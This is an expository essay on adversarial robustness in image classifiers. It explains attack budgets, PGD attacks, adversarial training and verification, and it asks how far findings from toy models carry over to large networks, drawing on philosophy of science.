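# Adversarial robustness in toy models and in realistic image classifiers: how far small-scale findings carry over

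## Adversarial examples and the range from toy models to large image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong although its true class is unchanged. In the usual case, a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training, labels a photograph "truck" but labels it "car" after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that a carefully chosen, imperceptible change could alter a network's prediction on a test image more or less at will, and that many of the altered images also fooled networks with different layers or different training images. Newer systems have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open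 Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures, and lowered the accuracy of both.

Nobody can list what a large classifier responds to, so researchers often study toy models, which are simplified networks or data distributions in which they know or can calculate the quantities of interest. Mechanisms are easier to prove in toy models than in the classifiers people rely on, so how much of the theory of adversarial examples applies in practice depends on whether toy findings still hold in large networks.

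### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let x be this list, y the correct class, and δ the perturbation, which is the list of changes an attacker adds to x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of δ under a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the ordinary length √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so the attacker may make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

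Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, which is why many budgets are written as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight steps. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour pictures, while 4/255 is usual for the larger photographs of ImageNet and 0.3, nearly a third of the whole range, is common for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Because these limits differ, scores on the three datasets are not directly comparable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5, half the range, can turn any picture uniformly grey, which puts a ceiling on sensible budgets.

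To find a good perturbation, the attacker runs training backwards, in a sense. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for an ℓ∞ budget repeats this update:

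$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that would increase the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. PGD uses only the direction and moves every value by the same small step α. The projection Π then returns any value that has moved outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel began at 0.50 and the budget is 0.3, a step to 0.81 is cut back to 0.80. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, enough to reach the edge of the budget and then keep searching along it. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker typically follows the gradient itself and shrinks the perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. *Explaining and Harnessing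 Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker works within the perturbation budget. A figure measured by running an attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause errors on more images. One MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Under increasingly strong attacks, the same network scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starts per image. Many researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and can also succeed on images where PGD fails. *Adversarial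 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies of 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack for one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-101.

Adversarial training is the main defence. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, one minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

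$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. The effect is large on MNIST, where an ordinarily trained network of the same design as the resistant one classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% after FGSM, the weakest of the attacks above. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) takes entries from the public leaderboard RobustBench, and the best of these on CIFAR-10 reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

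### The scale, and what each step up loses

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that linear classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, though people had seen these as a flaw of deep networks in particular. This is a good reason to hope that simple models can explain the problem. Studies now cover models of every size, from linear classifiers to the largest vision models, and the table gives a typical case for each size.

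| Setting | Numbers per input | Classes | Example of a network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data given by a formula | any | often 2 | linear classifier | one per input number |
| Artificial features | 7 | 7 | two-layer bottleneck network | 28 |
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey pixels | 784 | 10 | small convolutional network | about 3 million |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour pixels | 3,072 | 10 | small vision transformer | about 21 million |
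| ImageNet, usually 224 × 224 colour pixels | 150,528 | 1,000 | robust ResNet-101 to ConvNeXt-L | 44.5 to 197.8 million |
| Large pretrained vision model, 256 × 256 crops | 196,608 | no fixed list | DINOv3 | 6.7 billion |

With data given by a formula, almost everything is a matter of calculation. Suppose a fair coin sets the class y to +1 or −1, and the input x then comes from a bell-shaped cloud of points with spread σ around the centre yμ, where μ is a fixed list of numbers. The best possible classifier is the sign of μ·x, and no amount of training will beat it. For any linear classifier with weights w and no offset, one can also write down the robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget without attacking anything:

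$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector. The worst attack moves each input number by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the classifier's margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. No stronger attack exists, so this figure is exact, not an upper bound.

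A tiny trained network gives up some of this, since its weights come from training and the researcher has to inspect them, but its inputs still have a known meaning. In the smallest case illustrated in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), each of seven input numbers is the evidence for one of seven classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network, which has 28 weights, must squeeze the seven numbers into two and then recover the class from those two. This forces the directions it uses for different classes to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because the correct class follows from the inputs by a rule, the experimenters can recompute it after an attack and discard any apparent success in which the correct class changed. Because the network is linear, they can also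 derive the best ℓ2 perturbation for pushing an input from one given class towards another. PGD came close to this perturbation, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 across three sizes of network, where 1 would mean the same direction.

MNIST is where the formula disappears. No equation generates handwritten digits, so nobody knows the best possible classifier, and nobody has a list of the features that a trained network uses. An exact attack is still within reach, though. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so the network as a whole is a patchwork of linear pieces. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) states the attack on such an MNIST network as the problem of finding

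$$\max_{\lVert a\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ f(x+a)_j - f(x+a)_i$$

where f gives the ten class scores, i is the class the network first assigned and j is a wrong one. With an on-or-off variable for each unit whose state is in doubt, a solver can settle the question: it finds a perturbation that works or proves that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, obtained the first exact result of this kind for an MNIST classifier. At ε = 0.1 they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and a proof of safety for all the others. Their solver also turned up more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did, so even at this size such attacks miss some.

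The exact method has no sharp size limit. Tjeng and colleagues applied it to networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs and certified some CIFAR-10 images. But the number of on-off combinations can double with every undecided unit, and the vision transformers now common in image work are not piecewise linear. From CIFAR-10 upwards, most robust accuracies are therefore upper bounds from PGD or AutoAttack. Experimenters also have to assume that a small enough perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, since they have no rule for checking it. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on people in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and human subjects also misclassified many of the images it still got wrong. Some of those images were arguably no longer adversarial examples, because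 the attack had spoiled the picture.

Like toy models, CIFAR-10 classifiers take little enough compute to train that experiments can be repeated many times. When Stevinson and colleagues moved from their toy task to images, they trained vision transformers on four small-image datasets, with four bottleneck widths and five random seeds for each combination. The resulting 80 networks were enough to separate the effect of the bottleneck from random variation between training runs. Small images are also more common on the RobustBench leaderboard. Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel counted there, 156 classify 32 × 32 images and 30 classify ImageNet photographs.

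Researchers working at ImageNet scale are more likely to download trained networks than to train their own. Reznik and colleagues took four from public collections, all trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack. The least robust, a ResNet-101, is also the smallest, and it was trained with a shorter schedule, a different optimiser and weaker image augmentation than the other three. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to size or architecture and how much to training. The scores come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so they have a sampling error of about plus or minus three percentage points.

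Large pretrained models take even more computation to train. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter network from Meta that learned without labels on 256 GPUs, mostly from 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The network has no built-in classes, so users train a small classifier on its outputs. Its smaller versions were still a strong general-purpose baseline in *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It used attacks with no norm limit, so its results are not robust accuracies in the sense used here.

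Adversarial training at this size is rare because it often multiplies an already large amount of compute. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates the increase at five to ten times. The paper reports adversarial training of a version of CLIP, a network that classifies a picture by matching it to captions. OpenAI's ordinary CLIP scored 76.6% on clean ImageNet images and 0% under attack at 4/255. The adversarially trained version scored 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under the same attack. Its training took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU chips and used more than five billion samples in the first of three stages. Few groups could afford to train such a model five times to measure how much its results depend on the random seed.

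Whether a model counts as a "toy" depends on what it is compared with. Stevinson and colleagues call their transformer on CIFAR "realistic", which is fair in comparison with a network of 28 weights, since the transformer has some 750,000 times as many parameters and takes real pictures as input. In the same year, Reznik and colleagues described MNIST and CIFAR-10 as "relatively simple, low-resolution datasets", which is equally fair in comparison with ImageNet. The 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model has roughly 300 times as many parameters as the CIFAR transformer. Parameter count is not the only relevant difference, however, because the smallest DINOv3 network, at 21 million parameters, is about the size of that transformer but was trained very differently. The CIFAR transformer learned from 50,000 tiny pictures, while the small DINOv3 network learned from the 6.7-billion-parameter model,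 which had itself trained on well over a billion photographs.

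## What it means for a toy finding to carry over

A finding carries over when it holds in a toy model and also in a realistic classifier. But one toy experiment can suggest several claims at once, and some of them carry over much more easily than others. Take adversarial training on MNIST, which is a toy problem next to ImageNet. A researcher could use it to argue for any of these:

- An effect is possible: a network can classify images accurately and also resist attack.
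- The effect has a certain direction: adversarial training raises robust accuracy.
- The effect has a certain size: adversarial training raises robust accuracy by about 89 percentage points.
- A certain mechanism produces the effect: adversarial training works by making the network ignore small changes in brightness.
- An intervention will work: a filter that erases small changes in brightness will protect other classifiers too.

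One robust MNIST network shows that robustness is possible, but not that adversarial training usually helps. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, for example, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Adversarial training barely improved an already well-tuned model, and several models that used only 5 to 8 bits of numerical precision did better without it. Yet adversarial training made CLIP, a large network, much more robust, which this experiment alone would have given little reason to expect.

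The 89-point gain in the list is for MNIST under FGSM. CLIP gained 60 points on ImageNet, at a perturbation budget about 19 times smaller, and nobody could have worked out either figure from the other. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, uses an invented example from development economics to explain why the size of an effect is so hard to predict. Suppose small loans raise a household's welfare by letting it invest in durable goods, and older people tend to invest more. The loans may then help in two places for the same reason but help much more where people are older. A researcher needs to know that the same steps occur in a new place to predict that loans will have some effect there, but predicting how much they will help also requires knowing how strongly each step depends on the one before and how old the people are.

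Even effects of the same size can have different causes. LaFollette and Shanks (1995) give an example from physiology in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*. Pigs and humans both make phenol easier to excrete by attaching another molecule to it. But pigs attach glucuronic acid to 95% of the phenol, whereas humans attach sulphate to 80% and glucuronic acid to only 12%.

Galloway and colleagues found a similarly specific mechanism in the MNIST networks that Mądry's group had trained to resist PGD. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, 29 were close to zero, and the other three each had a single non-zero weight, so the layer only rescaled each pixel and applied a threshold. Thresholding works as a defense here because most of a digit's background is pure black (0), and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it to 0.3 at most. A unit that outputs zero for anything below 0.3 removes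 the perturbation there.

The values in a colour photograph are spread along the whole range, so a filter that deleted changes of this size would also delete much of the picture. The account of the mechanism can therefore be right about MNIST while the intervention fails on ImageNet. An intervention can also carry over when its mechanism does not. Adversarial training, for example, works on photographs, where a threshold like this is very unlikely to be the reason.

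### The inference from toy to real classifier

Suppose that an experimenter finds that some property makes toy networks less robust, and concludes that it makes a large image classifier less robust as well. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The effect holds in the toy model.
2. Researchers measure robustness comparably in the toy model and in the real classifier.
3. The real data and the real network meet the conditions that produce the effect in the toy.
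4. No other cause in the real network hides the effect or outweighs it.

An effect reported in a toy model may not exist even there if the experimenter used a weak attack. A common failure is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients steer the attack in the wrong direction and a fragile network looks robust. In early 2018 Athalye and colleagues re-tested defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to Galloway and colleagues, adversarial training with PGD was the only defence without a mathematical guarantee that proved as robust as claimed. Many of the others showed gradient masking, or their inventors had tested them only against weak attacks. Exact attacks on the smallest toy models avoid this problem.

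Different attack budgets are enough to make the second premise false. The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST lets an attacker move an image by up to 8.4 in ℓ2 distance, as Galloway and colleagues calculate, while the usual budget for CIFAR-10 allows only about 1.7.

It is easy to misidentify the conditions that produce an effect, even in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks in high dimensions. If a classifier adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε can shift the sum by εmn, which grows with n. Tanay and Griffin objected that the sum also grows with n when there is no attack, so linearity alone is not enough to explain adversarial examples. Galloway and colleagues report experiments that support this objection.

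The bell-shaped clouds described earlier make it possible to see what else the argument needs. Let every entry of the centre μ equal the same number s, which is the strength of the signal in each input. The best classifier then weights all inputs equally, and the formula for robust accuracy becomes

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(s-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose n = 784, as on MNIST, with a spread σ of 1 and a budget ε of 0.2. If the signal s in each input is 0.1, the linear classifier gets 99.7% of clean examples right and 0.3% of attacked ones. If s is 0.3, it gets practically all clean examples right and 99.7% of attacked ones. In this model, extra dimensions make a classifier more fragile when s is smaller than ε and more robust when s is larger. So a researcher who carries the finding of fragility over to other linear, high-dimensional classifiers also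 has to check that s is smaller than ε.

### An attacker with two weaknesses to choose from

Other causes are the hardest thing to rule out, because an attacker uses whichever weakness is cheapest. Imagine a network with two separate weaknesses. Cause A lets the attacker force an error with a perturbation of length 0.5, and cause B with one of length 0.6. The distance to the nearest error is the smaller of the two:

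$$d = \min(d_A, d_B) = \min(0.5,\ 0.6) = 0.5$$

If an experimenter removes A completely, the distance rises by only a fifth, to 0.6. The experimenter may decide that A hardly matters, although A made the smallest successful attack possible. Removing B instead would leave the distance unchanged, although B alone is enough to keep the network almost as fragile as it was before A was removed.

Suppose a mechanism, A, is enough to cause errors in both a toy network and a larger one. If A is the toy network's only source of fragility, removing it would eliminate that fragility, but other mechanisms may cause most of the larger network's errors. Stevinson and colleagues' tiny networks, for example, can show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not how much of a large classifier's vulnerability is due to it.

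The apparent importance of A also depends on the budget. Suppose every test image has the distances above. At a budget of 0.55, removing A raises robust accuracy from 0% to 100%. At a budget of 0.7, removing A leaves it at 0%. Two groups using these different budgets could both report robust accuracy correctly and still disagree about whether A matters.

All this assumes that the attacker has to use one weakness or the other. Sometimes the attacker can combine them. If the network is linear near the image, and A and B correspond to perpendicular directions that both lower its margin, an ℓ2 attacker can push along both at once. The distance to an error is then

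$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.5^2 + 1/0.6^2}} \approx 0.38$$

In this network, removing A raises the distance from 0.38 to 0.6, and removing B raises it to 0.5, so both causes look important. A is equally strong in both networks, but removing it raises the distance by 0.22 in this one and by 0.1 in the other. Nobody could calculate that difference from a toy model containing only A.

Biologists have found a real case of one process hiding another. It is the main example in the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. The first phase of metabolism is similar in both animals, and even faster in mice, but in the second phase mice, unlike rats, detoxify the product extremely well. Someone who compared only the first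 phase would expect mice to be at least as vulnerable as rats.

### How philosophers of science treat toy models and extrapolation

Steel asked how anyone could know whether humans are more like the rats or the mice. Giving people aflatoxin in a trial would be unethical. Yet to be sure that the rat is a good model, researchers seem to need to know already what aflatoxin does in people, which would make the rats unnecessary. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. The problem also arises in economics. Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that some econometric methods require so much information about the target population that researchers could work out the effect from that information alone.

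Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the model and the target at the stages where they are most likely to differ in a way that matters. For aflatoxin, researchers compared metabolism across the species, then looked for the resulting DNA damage in rats and in human cells in a dish. On both measures, the rat was a better model of humans than the mouse. Rats also showed fewer of the relevant DNA changes than human cells did, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound on the effect in humans, while admitting that living rats and cells in a dish are not a fair comparison. Khosrowi describes the aim of Steel's method more modestly, as showing that a cause makes some difference in the target. That supports a claim about the possibility or direction of an effect, but not about its size.

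The circle is less of a problem for neural networks than for people. Anyone with enough computing power can attack a real classifier, retrain it and attack it again, so experimenters can often test directly whether the direction and size of an effect carry over. Mechanism is much harder to test, because without a full list of a large network's features, an explanation based on features has to rely on partial comparisons of the kind Steel describes.

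In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, a paper on what toy models are good for, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) define them as extremely simple and strongly idealised models of a phenomenon. They call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory and autonomous if it does not. For example, a model of the Sun and a single planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. It leaves out the other planets, but a physicist can use the theory to add them back and correct the orbit.

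Reutlinger and colleagues' main example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and an agent moves when fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid is segregated, although no agent prefers segregation. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives "how-possibly" understanding, meaning that it identifies a possible cause of segregation. "How-actually" understanding would require knowing that this process produced segregation in, say, Chicago. Even if the model describes how people would behave if nothing else interfered, income and other factors do interfere, and there is no general law for combining them with the preferences in the model.

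Most toy models of adversarial examples seem to be autonomous in this sense. The formula for two clouds of points is exact, but researchers have no established theory for correcting it to account for photographs, dozens of layers and a particular training run, so the premise about other causes needs evidence from real networks.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls this problem "link uncertainty", meaning a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. Sullivan was writing about neural networks as models of other things, such as disease, but the idea applies equally well when a network is the thing to be explained. In Schelling's case, reducing link uncertainty requires evidence that personal preferences drive real moves, and no evidence of "a different overriding causal factor". The first empirical tests came about twenty years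 after the model and gave it limited support.

One can object that some toy models are so unlike their targets that no amount of evidence will connect them. Reutlinger and colleagues ask whether toy models are more than "mathematized science fiction". A network with 28 weights and seven invented features has little in common with an ImageNet classifier, and studying it may explain only that network. The objection deserves to be taken seriously because, as Sullivan argues, one can fully understand how Schelling's grid works without understanding why cities are segregated.

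The usual reply is that some toy models aim only to show what is possible. Schelling wanted to know whether segregation could arise without openly racist attitudes, and his grid doesn't have to resemble a real city to show that. Similarly, a single vulnerable linear classifier refutes the idea that only deep networks have adversarial examples. Galloway and colleagues also use their threes and sevens to provide a counterexample. Their model with the highest accuracy on clean digits was also the most vulnerable, which contradicts the assumption that higher test accuracy means a better model. This defence is sound because a counterexample only has to hold in the toy model, but it doesn't extend to claims about what makes existing classifiers fragile.

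*It's not a game* (Nguyen, 2019) offers a more ambitious defence, arguing that a model can be accurate without being similar to its target. On this view, a toy model trades precision for generality, and reading it too literally is a mistake. The 28-weight network might then represent a general statement, such as "when the directions for two features overlap, changing one disturbs the other", which could be true of a large classifier even if none of the toy's numbers are. That seems right, and it is a good way to read many toy results. But researchers still have to test whether the general statement is true of the large classifier, and whether the disturbance there is big enough to matter.

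Toy models can also suggest what to test. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which agents who meet exchange all their money. The model was unrealistic, but it led to a second one, in which agents save a share, that fits real incomes better. LaFollette and Shanks warn against confusing this use with proof, since a good source of hypotheses may be a poor way to test them. A scientist who studied phenol in pigs would reasonably guess that humans process it the same way, and only measurements on humans would show that the guess was wrong.

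## Whether a robustness score means the same thing at different scales

The robust accuracy of a toy network usually can't be compared directly with that of an ImageNet classifier, even though both are percentages. Besides the network itself, the figure depends on the perturbation budget, the number of inputs, the strength of the attack and the rule for counting errors, and all four usually change between a toy model and a large classifier.

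### Converting one budget into another

If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is √(ε² + ε² + …), which is ε√d. No perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is longer. For the usual budgets this gives:

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | ℓ∞ budget (ε) | Largest ℓ2 change (ε√d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.7 |
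| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.1 |

Whether ImageNet classifiers face a harder test than CIFAR-10 classifiers depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's budget. The ImageNet attacker has the smallest per-pixel budget of the three datasets, but it can move an image 3.5 times as far in ℓ2 distance as the CIFAR-10 attacker can.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proposes comparing images of different sizes by holding the change per pixel constant, so that the ℓ2 budget grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. This keeps the average ratio between the length of the image and the length of the perturbation the same, so it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. By that standard, the MNIST attacker is nearly ten times as strong as the CIFAR-10 attacker, and people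 accept the larger MNIST budget only because a digit stays readable under a lot of noise.

The conversion also gives only a maximum, and it doesn't make an ℓ2 budget equivalent to an ℓ∞ one. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly over the picture changes each value by only 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps. An attacker who uses it all on one value can change that value by half the range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. According to Bunzel, the leading network under the ℓ2 budget has a robust accuracy of 87.28%, and the leading network under the ℓ∞ budget has one of 75.28%. Although the networks differ, they classify the same pictures and use the same defence, so most of the 12-point gap probably comes from the budget.

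Perturbation budgets are also hard to compare because papers use different units. Some researchers divide the ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, so a budget of 0.005 in one paper and 0.5 in another may be on different scales. Others rescale the pixels before training and give ε in the new units. Simon-Gabriel's group did this for its training settings, so readers have to multiply those ε values by 0.2 to convert them to the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

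### Whether larger inputs make a network more fragile

Even when two experiments use the same ℓ∞ budget ε, a large difference in the number of network inputs could matter. The worst attack on a linear classifier changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum has one term for every input.

Random noise does much less damage because its effects on the inputs mostly cancel. If all d weights have size 1/√d and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by about ε. The attacker changes it by ε√d, which is 28 times as much for an MNIST digit and 388 times for an ImageNet photograph.

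Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this calculation to deep networks. For a small perturbation, a network is approximately linear, and the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The worst increase in the loss is then about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow's group had expected the damage to grow in proportion to d. But training usually starts from random weights whose variance is proportional to 1/d, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the sum of the absolute values of d such weights grows like √d. These starting weights also keep the ordinary score about the same size as d grows, which answers Tanay and Griffin's objection that the ordinary score grows along with the attack, at least for networks that haven't been trained yet.

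Simon-Gabriel's group proved the √d growth for untrained ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that most modern classifiers use. Under the same assumptions, the ℓ2 length of the gradient does not depend on d, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget gains nothing from a larger image. Two experimenters testing the same untrained networks could therefore disagree about whether input size matters if one fixed the ℓ∞ budget and the other fixed the ℓ2 budget.

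To test the theory on trained networks, the group enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of absolute gradients grew in proportion to √d, so vulnerability rose. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect, and strong enough training removed it.

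The experiment supports the claim that larger inputs are more fragile, but only for very small perturbations and not for every training method. Its attacks used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The small budget is sensible for detecting the trend, since an ordinarily trained network fails on nearly every image at 8/255 whatever its input size. But little can be inferred from the trend about robust accuracy at the usual budget. The trend also may not hold for the adversarially trained networks that fill the leaderboards, since PGD training can remove it.

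Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They argue that vulnerability is caused primarily by the distribution of the data rather than its dimension, and they give a class of images for which dimension and robustness have no fundamental link. For example, suppose each pixel of a small picture becomes a block of 64 identical pixels. A classifier can average each block and pass the result to a network for small pictures. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can change a block's average by at most ε, so robust accuracy is exactly the same as before the enlargement.

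Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the classifiers rather than the pictures, and think that higher resolution should help. In a second experiment, they sorted about 80,000 ImageNet photographs into 12 broad classes. PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full 256-pixel photographs than on shrunken copies.

For comparisons with toy models, the warning applies mainly to networks trained in the ordinary way and tested at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The √d rule predicts that a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs will be about 21 times as sensitive as a toy network with seven, even if the mechanism under study is equally strong in both. An experimenter who finds the larger network more fragile can't attribute the extra fragility to the mechanism without first accounting for the effect of input dimension.

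### Exact answers on small networks, upper bounds on large ones

Even with matching budgets, the score of a small network may be exact while the score of a large one is only an upper bound, because the exact score can be too hard to compute. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Their proof uses the fact that ReLU units can represent any logical formula, so finding an adversarial example can be as hard as finding values that make a formula true. Many real networks are easier than this worst case, but the difficulty tends to rise with the number of units.

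Tjeng's group left the search to a general mixed-integer solver. Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. The program calculates a range for every unit's input, given all the perturbations that the budget allows. A unit whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative behaves linearly and causes no trouble.
2. For each remaining unit, it replaces the bend in the ReLU with straight lines above and below, and uses these to calculate a lower limit on the margin between the correct class and its rivals.
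3. If the lower limit is positive, no adversarial example exists. If it isn't, the program picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. It repeats the calculation for each case until it has proved every case safe, found an adversarial example, or run out of time.

Certified accuracy, the share of images that a verifier proves safe, is a lower bound on exact robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds can be equal on a small network, but on a larger one there is a gap between them, which can be too wide to tell which of two networks is more robust.

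For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) on the field's annual contest, includes results for two seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds of computation per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of the test images safe for the narrower network and left 6.6% undecided, so the true share is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider network it proved 60.3% safe and left 14.3% undecided, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

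The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, which won overall, proved all 18 of the properties set for that network. These ranged from perturbing a single pixel to perturbing all 150,528 input values, so the 18 proofs don't amount to a robust accuracy for ImageNet. The tool's results on CIFAR-100 classifiers, which sort small pictures into 100 classes and here had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, are a better guide to what is routine. It settled 160 of those 200 cases, each in 100 seconds or less.

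Vision transformers are harder to verify. The two in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases at a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. ACT, another verifier, reported proofs for all 200, but the test's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples and warn that the test may not catch a verifier that "proves" false statements. The CIFAR transformers that Stevinson's group trained are well over 200 times as large as the two in the competition.

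Even exact verification can give wrong results, because verifiers contain bugs and computers round numbers. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which returned one.

### How close ordinary attacks come

On small networks, researchers can check attacks against exact results. Marro and Lombardi computed the exact distance from each image to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes, for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The best result from a pool of seven standard attacks overestimated this distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Errors this small change the measured robust accuracy only for images whose exact distance is just inside the perturbation budget.

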